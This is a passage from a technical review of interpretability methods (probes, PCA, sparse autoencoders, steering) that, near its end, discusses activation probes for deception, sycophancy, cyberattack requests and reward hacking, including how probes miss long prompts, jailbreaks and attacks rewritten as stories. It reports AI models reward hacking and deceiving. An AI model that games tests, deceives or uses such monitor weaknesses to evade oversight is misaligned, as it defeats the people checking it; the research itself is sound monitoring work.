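inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error, the share of neurons needed on each token fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 models. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the larger models have many more neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method produced almost the same selectivity. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

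*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), however, reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts too. The findings may differ partly because the studies use different criteria for what counts as unrelated. The "John" neuron, for example, looks mixed or unmixed depending on whether one considers its inputs or its output. The choice of texts also matters, because a neuron with one role in ordinary text could have a different role elsewhere. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

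### What legible neurons would mean for probes and PCA

Suppose the strongest version of the claim is true and every neuron has exactly one meaning. Most probes and PCA studies use the residual stream, where the neurons' outputs add together. Take two perfectly legible neurons, one active only for truth and the other only for formality, with output vectors

o_1 = (1, 0) and o_2 = (0.6, 0.8)

These are the feature directions from the running example. Without any change to the neurons, a readout along the truth neuron's output vector still picks up formality, and PCA can still mix truth and formality.

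With more neurons, the overlaps add up. The largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions in its residual stream and needs 286,000 neurons on a token, which is more than 50 neurons per dimension. If every neuron had value 1 and a random output vector of length 1, a readout along one neuron's vector would contain a signal of 1 and interference with a standard deviation of about 7. Real neurons have unequal values and non-random output vectors, and many may contribute to the same feature, so this does not estimate the noise in a real probe. But a single activation cannot in general determine that many separate values, even if we know which neurons are active. Later layers must therefore rely on combined contributions rather than on each neuron's separate value.

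Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, similarly argue that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the model's low-dimensional residual stream. The vector that one feature adds can then overlap with the vector that another uses to read its input, creating a connection even when it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku many such connections link features that never appeared together in millions of tokens. These overlaps do no harm to the model on ordinary text, but they can distort a probe applied to unusual text where the two features do appear together.

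If neurons are legible, researchers could avoid this source of mixing by analysing the neurons' values directly. Each neuron has its own axis, so the others don't interfere when reading it. When the values are uncorrelated and have different variances, PCA recovers the individual neurons. But real neurons often activate together, and if two neurons are positively correlated with equal variances, PCA finds their sum and difference. A label can also correlate with several neurons, and the difference in means would then include all of them.

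Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Harmful text can involve weapons, fraud or threats, so a good detector may have to combine many neurons. If so, probes detect harmful text better than single neurons because they mix features.

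The dispute about neurons therefore does little to weaken the case for superposition in the residual stream. Even Linsefors, who doubts that MLP neurons use superposition, expects it there. It is much less clear that superposition causes most of the mixing in the directions researchers find. The failure of truth probes on negated statements and the effect of massive activations on PCA could both occur without more features than dimensions.

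Superposition probably matters most for rare features, because interference that obscures a rare feature's values can be negligible for a common one. Most probes are for concepts that are common in their data, so other causes probably explain more of the mixing in those probes than superposition does.

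## Whether sparse methods recover cleaner features

When only a few features are active at a time, activations cluster along particular lines and planes. A covariance matrix does not capture this pattern, and a linear readout cannot fully use it. Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to use it, so in principle they can separate features that PCA mixes. However, they have to learn the feature directions from data, and the directions they learn are often mixtures too.

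### Why sparsity can choose the axes

Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, so that h = Wf, and suppose the features are uncorrelated with equal variance s². For any rotation Q,

h = (WQ)(Qᵀf) and C = s² WWᵀ = s² (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ

The rotated directions WQ and rotated values Qᵀf reconstruct every activation and fit the covariance matrix exactly as well as W and f do. But if most entries of f are zero, the rotation usually makes most of them nonzero.

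In the running example, with truth along w_1 = (1, 0) and formality along w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), a 45-degree rotation of this kind gives the two principal components. Both pairs of directions rebuild every activation exactly:

| Features present | Amounts of w_1 and w_2 | Sum of absolute values | Amounts of the two components | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.89 and 0.45 | 1.34 |
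| Formality only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.89 and −0.45 | 1.34 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.79 and 0 | 1.79 |

If we prefer the pair with the smaller average sum, we choose the feature directions unless truth and formality appear together more than about 1.6 times as often as exactly one of them does. If the features are independent, each would have to appear more than about 76 per cent of the time for that to happen. Sparsity therefore identifies the right axes only when features often appear separately.

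### Recovering values when the directions are known

Sparse coding looks for a set of values z_1, …, z_n that rebuilds an activation and is mostly zero. It minimizes

½ ‖h − (z_1 w_1 + … + z_n w_n)‖² + λ (|z_1| + … + |z_n|)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalises nonzero values, and λ sets the balance between them. FISTA, a standard algorithm, starts with every value at zero, then repeatedly adjusts all the values to reduce the error and shrinks each one towards zero by a fixed amount. Because it adjusts the values together, it can account for overlaps between directions. With only truth present and λ = 0.1, it returns 0.9 for truth and 0 for formality, whereas projecting onto each direction gives 1 and 0.6.

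Sparse coding also works for the three directions 120 degrees apart, which PCA cannot find. Suppose the values are never negative and at most two features are active. The three directions add up to zero, so the only other way to rebuild an activation is to add the same amount to all three values. At least one true value is zero, so that amount must be positive, which increases the sum of the values that sparse coding penalizes. With a small enough λ, sparse coding therefore recovers the true values almost exactly.

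An SAE replaces this calculation with a fixed encoder, which is much cheaper to run. In the basic version, entry j has the value

z_j = ReLU(v_j · h + b_j)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = c + z_1 ŵ_1 + z_2 ŵ_2 + …

where b_j and c are learned offsets and the hats mark learned directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the values, as in sparse coding. Each entry thus has a readout direction v_j and a feature direction ŵ_j, which can differ for the same reasons that a probe's weights differ from a feature's direction.

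The encoder also has the limits of a linear readout, because adding an offset and a ReLU does not let a single entry detect a feature that no linear probe can classify. Sparse coding does not have this limit. (Some SAEs keep only the k highest scores on each input, which makes the entries compete. This argument does not cover them.)

### Learning the directions

Nobody knows the feature directions of a language model in advance. Classical dictionary learning estimates them by alternately finding sparse values with the directions fixed and improving the directions with the values fixed. An SAE learns its encoder and its directions together. Neither method is guaranteed to find the right directions, because many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations fairly well.

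*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) shows that superposition alone does not make features impossible to identify. It considers a function that adds up separate responses to many features, where each response depends on the input's inner product with one direction. An algorithm that can query this function at inputs of its choice recovers every direction with a nonlinear response, even when there are more directions than dimensions, as long as no two are nearly identical. If the responses were linear, the directions would not be identifiable. The problem is different for sparse coding and SAEs, which only observe the activations that texts produce.

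*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested the two problems separately on synthetic activations with more features than dimensions. Active features took values between 0 and 1, and the label was whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in training and from the second half in the test. Every feature appeared in training, but the test combinations did not. A method could therefore do well in training by relying on the features that usually accompanied feature 1, or by cancelling only their interference, and then fail the test.

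The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each method's recovered values, and a linear probe on the activations themselves. Sparse coding with the true directions was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. With learned directions, sparse coding was 92 per cent accurate for up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for the linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with more features. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

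In further experiments, the failures came mainly from the learned directions. When the researchers kept an SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with FISTA, the recovered values hardly improved. With 5,000 features, classical dictionary learning also produced poor directions, with a cosine of only about 0.25 to the true ones. In a smaller problem with 100 features in 47 dimensions, increasing the data to 1,000 training examples raised the correlation between recovered and true values from about 0.5 to 0.98 for sparse coding. SAEs did not match sparse coding with any amount of data tested.

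Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on activations from two language models, using eight text classification datasets:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding with learned directions | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| SAE | 94.63% | 92.21% |

In Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six, but its average lead over the probe was under 0.2 percentage points. The language-model test shows that sparse coding is practical with 16,384 learned directions. It does not show whether sparse coding generalizes better than a probe to new combinations of concepts in a real model, because the test did not withhold any combinations. No public benchmark does this for natural text.

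### Interpretability scores for PCA and SAEs

The first direct comparison with PCA in language models favoured SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to describe what activated each direction, then to predict the direction's values on other text from that description. They scored interpretability as the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In the early layers of a small Pythia model's residual stream, SAE directions scored far higher than principal components, random directions or single entries of the activation. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

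Part of the advantage may come from the test, because it is easier to write a short description of something that is absent from most text. SAE entries are usually zero, whereas a principal component is nonzero on nearly every token. There are also many more SAE entries than components, so each entry needs to account for less. A researcher who wants a broad summary of how activations vary may still learn more from a few components than from thousands of precise entries.

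Cunningham and colleagues ran an experiment on a model's behaviour that avoids this problem. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and replaced some of its activation values with those from a sentence that named a different person. To change the model's predictions by a given amount, they needed to edit fewer SAE directions than principal components, and the edits were smaller. Directions trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity was responsible.

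Newer benchmarks mainly compare SAEs with one another. *CE-Bench* (2025) reports that, among SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries, the wider ones had higher interpretability scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. Simpler baselines outperformed SAEs on several of the tasks.

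The measures are not very reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from *SAEBench* and found that scores on two of them could fall as an SAE trained. Interpretability scores were steadier. They averaged 0.839 on one SAE, and two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.016 to be told apart from a single run of each. But repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other measures against synthetic activations with known features, but interpretability scores can't be checked this way because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

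### SAEs with nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE must learn good directions to score well. In one set of SAEs, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at or above 0.8. In a third, they fixed the encoder's readout directions instead.

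These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept with a single entry. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether one can change a model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match any given concept by chance.

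The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal about real features, so the result is less damaging than "nearly random" suggests. If a direction starts at r and a true feature direction w is orthogonal to it, with both unit vectors, the direction can move to 0.8r + 0.6w. Its cosine with r is then still 0.8, but its cosine with w has risen from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, like the one in the experiment, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

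SAEs with fully fixed decoder directions did worse on some measures. They explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 79 per cent for SAEs whose directions could move a limited amount and 85 per cent for fully trained ones. Their causal editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74. In one comparison they matched trained SAEs at identifying concepts, scoring 0.70, but that test uses the encoder's values, and their encoders were trained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs.

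Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries on each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent, while the other three recovered almost none.

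Even that kind of SAE depends on how many active entries the researcher allows. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies, including a synthetic experiment with 128 features. In that experiment, the recovery rate fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when the number of active entries allowed rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and researchers can't determine it from reconstruction error, because allowing more entries generally reduces the error.

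### SAE entries as probes

If SAE entries are closer to the model's own features than raw activations are, a probe on a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the SAE entries (usually 16 or 128) whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines, which used the original activations, included ordinary logistic regression and regression on principal components.

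Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline can favour whichever side has more versions to choose from. The researchers instead picked a method for each dataset by its validation results, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test results. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. SAE probes also brought no overall improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare. When the training data contained wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

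Probes that used SAE entries often did worse than logistic regression on new kinds of text. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE entry had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase. Sparsity had produced a very selective entry, but for a narrower concept than the researchers wanted.

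An apparent success for SAEs partly depended on a weak baseline. When the researchers combined each SAE entry's values across all the tokens in a text, SAE probes beat a baseline that used only the last token on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. When the baseline also used all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

SAE entries were useful for inspecting data. One entry active on ungrammatical sentences helped reveal that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and it classified the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did. But the researchers could also find such errors with logistic regression. They note that even a perfect set of features might improve probes only slightly, so these results are better evidence about whether SAEs are worth using for classification than about whether their directions are correct.

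The evidence on steering is similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. A mean difference computed from activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE entries scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE.

### How SAEs create mixtures

The preference for few active entries can itself produce mixed directions when one feature implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of pigs and mammals. Suppose a model stores "mammal" and "pig" along orthogonal directions w_m and w_p of length one. A text about a pig contains both features, so its activation is w_m + w_p. There are two ways to rebuild it exactly:

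| Learned directions | Active entries on a pig text | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|
| w_m and w_p | Mammal and pig | 2 |
| w_m and (w_m + w_p)/√2 | Pig only | 1.41 |

A sparse autoencoder can represent a pig with two active entries, "mammal" and "pig", or with a single "pig" entry whose direction includes "mammal". Both options work equally well for other mammals, so the sparsity penalty favours the second, which uses fewer active entries for pigs. In this outcome, called absorption, the "mammal" entry has to stay at zero for pigs. The encoder can do this with the readout direction w_m − w_p, where w_m and w_p are the readout directions for "mammal" and "pig". It gives 1 on other mammals and 0 on pigs. Steering with the mixed "pig" direction may do little harm, since pigs are mammals. Using the "mammal" entry as a detector is riskier, because it misses every pig and its description wouldn't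 mention the exception.

A dictionary entry for words that start with S might be active on 95 per cent of such words but inactive on an irregular set of exceptions, where more specific entries have absorbed the information. In partial absorption, the general entry is still active but has a lower value. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines a related problem, in which entries that are active on a noun become inactive when an adjective is added. An inactive entry is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

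An SAE that is too small for the number of features has a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) associates with correlated features. Suppose an SAE has an entry that equals 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but has no entry for formality. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, the decoder minimizes its squared error by setting its offset to the average activation of the false statements. The best direction for the entry is then the mean difference m. If 60 per cent of true statements and 20 per cent of false ones are formal, the entry's direction is

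ŵ = w_1 + 0.4 w_2

The SAE merged truth with formality without using any labels. Adding an entry for formality would let the decoder separate the two directions, but the incentive for absorption would remain, as it did in the pig example, which had enough entries for both features.

Newer designs reduce these problems somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which organize their entries into nested sets, had less absorption and separated concepts better than other designs, but scored slightly worse on the usual reconstruction measures.

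Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding would not prevent absorption, because sparse coding also minimizes the sum of absolute values used in the pig example. Its more exact calculation also doesn't seem to make the learned features easier to understand. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that features from sparse coding and from SAEs were about equally interpretable.

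### Decomposing a steering vector or probe with an SAE

A mean-difference direction is a weighted sum of feature directions. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing such a direction through an SAE's encoder and reading off the active entries can give a badly misleading list of those features. They computed a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with a publicly available SAE.

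As a check, they decomposed a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The two lists of active entries were almost the same. The most active entry had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and the second most active had values of 36.3 and 35.9.

The encoder's offsets explain this. For one pair of activations, subtracting the encoder's scores before the ReLU gives

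(v_j · h⁺ + b_j) − (v_j · h⁻ + b_j) = v_j · (h⁺ − h⁻)

and the offset b_j cancels. But if we subtract the activations first and pass the result to the encoder, it calculates v_j · (h⁺ − h⁻) + b_j, which includes the offset again. For the most active entry, the offset was 86.2. On ordinary text it balances a component that is present in nearly every activation, but the subtraction has removed that component from the steering vector. Making the steering vector longer does not put it back.

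The encoder also cannot output negative values, which are necessary to represent a difference between activations. Of the SAE entries that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts that the steering vector subtracts. These entries should have negative values, but the encoder sets them to zero. It can also give a positive value to a different entry whose direction is roughly opposite. For example, one entry was active mainly on the subtracted prompts, and its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a second entry. Subtracting the first direction is much like adding the second, so the encoder gave the second entry a positive value even though it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

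Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations in each pair separately and then subtracting the SAE values. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. But each difference now contains the errors of two reconstructions. They had not yet tested this method.

One can also use the SAE's learned directions without its encoder. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, did this with steering vectors that make a vision-language model describe an image as something else, such as a pizza. For each vector, they searched for a weighted sum of a few decoder directions that pointed the same way. About 20 of the roughly 32,000 directions kept most of the steering effect. This is good evidence that a small number of SAE directions can describe these vectors, but when two directions are nearly opposite, as in Mayne and colleagues'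 example, quite different sets of directions can fit almost equally well.

Even a perfect decomposition of a probe's weights into feature directions may not show what the probe's score responds to. In the running example, the decomposition of the clean readout of truth would include a large negative amount of formality, although the readout's score does not respond to formality at all. The inner product v · ŵ_j of the probe's weights with each of the SAE's learned directions measures what the score responds to, but it is only as accurate as those directions.

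## Testing a direction and deciding what it can be used for

Researchers can use the same direction to support quite different claims. Someone with a truth direction might claim that the layer contains information about truth, that a linear map can read it, that the direction is truth's own, or that the model uses it when it answers. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence they require, and four of their levels match these claims:

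| Claim | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Representation | Some decoder, linear or not, predicts the feature better than a predictor that does not see the activation |
| A linear map can read it | Accessibility | A linear readout reaches a stated accuracy on a stated kind of text |
| The direction is the feature's own | Identification | The estimate matches w_j, apart from its sign and length |
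| The model uses it | Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route |

Two further levels apply to broader explanations. Functional substitution requires the model to behave the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation. Mechanistic faithfulness requires an explanation to predict the results of interventions that were not used to construct it.

A successful probe is evidence only that the information is present and linearly readable. Even networks with random weights make many properties of their inputs linearly readable, so a probe can predict a property that the trained model never uses. Shi and colleagues describe neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion.

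Evidence that the model uses a direction does not show that the direction represents a single feature either. In the running example, adding the mixed vector (1.3, 0.4) would change how the model treats truth, even though the vector also contains formality.

### Control labels and random directions

A linear probe has enough weights to fit arbitrary labels. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate 1,000 activations perfectly, however we label them. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a meaningful direction, and accuracy on new examples still needs to be compared with a baseline.

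*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from earlier research. A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example a random label for each word. The same words recur in the test data, so a probe can succeed by memorizing each word's label. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode the property. Conditional probing gives the probe a known variable, such as the word itself, and measures how much adding the activation improves its predictions.

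Random directions are a useful control when interpreting a direction from its top-scoring examples. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences that scored highest along a direction in BERT, an early language model. People found patterns in 80 per cent of the sets when the direction was a single entry of the activation and 82 per cent when it was random, compared with 14 per cent for sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing description of the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

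As a control for steering, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) shuffles the labels before computing the mean difference. This is a fairer comparison than a vector with random entries, because a shuffled mean difference still tends to point along directions in which activations vary most.

None of these controls shows whether the labels track the wrong feature. For example, a probe that detects formality instead of truth would easily outperform the random-label and random-direction controls.

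### Changing one property at a time

We can find out which features a score depends on by changing one property of a text and keeping the rest fixed. In the running example, a readout along w_1 rises by 1 when only truth changes and by 0.6 when only formality changes. The clean readout also rises by 1 when only truth changes, but it stays the same when only formality changes. Researchers should make both comparisons, since a readout that responds strongly to the intended property may also respond to others.

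Real texts are hard to match this closely. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on pairs with identical assistant replies but different instructions, which described the assistant as honest or deceptive. The probes read only the reply, which they cut off before it became true or false. A probe therefore can't use differences in the reply's wording, but the two activations can still differ in anything else that the instructions affect.

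Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on a new dataset that also used identical replies. On role-play scenarios, where the honest and deceptive replies differed, the best probe reached 0.706, so matched pairs were not enough to produce a general deception detector.

Another test withholds a combination of properties from the training data. Suppose the data contains formal true statements, informal true statements and informal false ones, but no formal false ones. With feature values of 0 and 1, the activations are (1.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The probe with the widest margin points along w_1 and classifies a statement as true when its score exceeds 0.5. This probe gets every training example right, but it misclassifies a formal false statement as true, because the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is therefore 0.6.

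A test set with the same three combinations would not reveal this error. A direction that passes the withheld test may not be the feature's own direction, because the clean readout passes too. The test also covers only the combinations the researcher thought to withhold.

### Comparing estimates of the direction

Comparing the probe's weights, the mean difference and the covariance-corrected pattern takes little computation. If the pattern lies close to the mean difference but the weights point in a different direction, the probe is probably cancelling interference. The match between the pattern and the mean difference does not confirm the feature's direction, because the correction tends to return the mean difference whatever the label tracks.

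It is more informative to compute the mean difference again on data with a different mix of other properties. In the running example, the mean difference was (1.3, 0.4) when true statements were more formal than false ones, and it is (1, 0) when formality is balanced. The two point in almost the same direction, but subtracting them gives

(1.3, 0.4) − (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.4) = 0.5 w_2

The change reveals the unwanted feature's direction. If both datasets had the same imbalance, the two estimates would agree and both would be wrong.

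### Rebuilding activations from named features

A probe predicts a feature from an activation. Shen and colleagues reverse this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from a list of named features:

h ≈ c + f_1 ŵ_1 + f_2 ŵ_2 + …

Here c is an offset and each ŵ_j is a fitted vector. The researchers fit the regression on one part of the data and measure the share of the activations' variance it leaves unexplained in the rest. They then remove one feature or group of features, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained share rises.

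An encoding probe can show when a linear probe predicts a feature only through its correlation with another. Suppose a layer stores truth but not formality, so h = f_1 w_1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 in the data. A linear probe for formality reaches an R² of 0.81 by reading truth. The encoding probe reconstructs the activations perfectly from both features. Its reconstruction is still perfect without formality, but removing truth leaves 19 per cent of the variance unexplained.

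The fitted vectors can also help to identify a feature's direction. Correlated features mix into the covariance-corrected pattern, but a regression that includes both truth and formality returns w_1 for truth. This works when the list includes every stored feature that correlates with truth, so the result depends on the researcher's list. (The regression that Shen and colleagues use also shrinks the fitted vectors somewhat.)

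Encoding probes, which reconstruct a model's activations from chosen features, were applied to BERT and to several versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. In the base version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. But removing speaker identity from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance less than removing phonetic features did. In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still read speech sounds, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction beyond what word identity provided, so word identity alone did not explain why probes can read grammar.

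A feature that contributes little to variance may still be important, since a rare feature contributes little even if it strongly affects what the model writes. Shen and colleagues also caution that richer sets of features can appear to contribute more, and that the method cannot show what the model uses.

### Why a mixed direction can be a good alarm

An alarm only has to give higher scores to the texts it should catch. Suppose harmful requests raise two features by 1 on average, and each feature varies independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. If we can read both features cleanly, their sum is a better detector than either alone, as long as both continue to indicate harm:

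| Feature 2 in new harmful texts | AUROC of feature 1 alone | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Still higher by 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| No different from harmless texts | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Lower by 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Whether mixing helps an alarm therefore depends on the texts it will monitor, which makes a change of distribution the most important test. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, made every test set differ from the training data. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training used short prompts and conversations with several turns. The tests included prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them harmless code:

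| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 13.55% |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 0.7% |

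Both linear probes learned their readout directions in the same way but combined the scores of individual tokens differently. The near-total failure on long prompts therefore came mainly from averaging the scores of a short request with those of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest moving average fixed this but caused many false alarms.

The selected probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it does not correspond to a single direction. It still missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Passing about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

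Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a mean-difference direction for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, computed the direction from simple synthetic code examples. The company found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks for AI agents. It reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's reasoning.

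Goodfire also looked for the internet texts that scored highest along the direction. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an image model that cheated by hiding information. Top examples are weak evidence on their own, but these share a specific theme despite being very different from the code that produced the direction. Because the texts only describe gaming a test, an agent could also raise the score by reading about the subject without cheating, which would cause a false alarm. False alarms on honest runs matter here because, when at least half of all runs involve hacking, an alarm that always goes off is right at least half the time.

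An accurate probe may also be unnecessary. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate flaw in the reward checker. A probe detected the hacking almost perfectly on held-out examples of the same task, but so did simple checks of the output, because the model had only learned to copy a value from the prompt. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues did test probes on data from a different distribution, using nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning. The probes often did better than language models prompted to do the same job, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. A probe should therefore have to beat simple text-based methods before anyone attributes its performance to its access to activations.

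Bajwa and Poesio tested three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the probe that did best on the new texts for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Probe | AUROC on similar texts | AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average over tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference, last token | 0.976 | 0.879 |

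Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The sycophancy probe's smaller drop is not strong evidence that it is a better probe, because the new texts changed the subject to arithmetic but kept the same template.

### Why steering needs a cleaner direction

Steering with a mixed vector adds all of its features to the activation, so a direction that detects a concept well can be a poor steering vector. In a benchmark of 500 concepts that Shi and colleagues review, mean-difference directions were among the best detectors. For steering, they scored 0.24, compared with 0.89 for prompting, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept with fluency and instruction following.

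To test steering properly, researchers need to try several strengths, measure the behaviours that should stay the same, and repeat the test with random vectors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in three models, using mean-difference directions and another language model to score each behaviour from 1 to 4. Only 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Each of these also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

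Many of these side effects made the model more or less elaborate. Cosine similarity between the steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained only 23 per cent. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because v_1 · v_2 is the same in either order. Later layers must transform the added vectors in different ways.

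Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to learn how a change in one layer affects a later one, then applied linear probes to the predicted result. In the cases it flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68 to 78 per cent of the time. A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which researchers sometimes use as a safety check, did not indicate that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

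Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No activation steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without causing greater side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects. When they changed the prompts from English to four other languages, the intended effect often survived, but fluency and relevance to the instruction suffered more than in English, which a test of the intended effect alone would not have shown.

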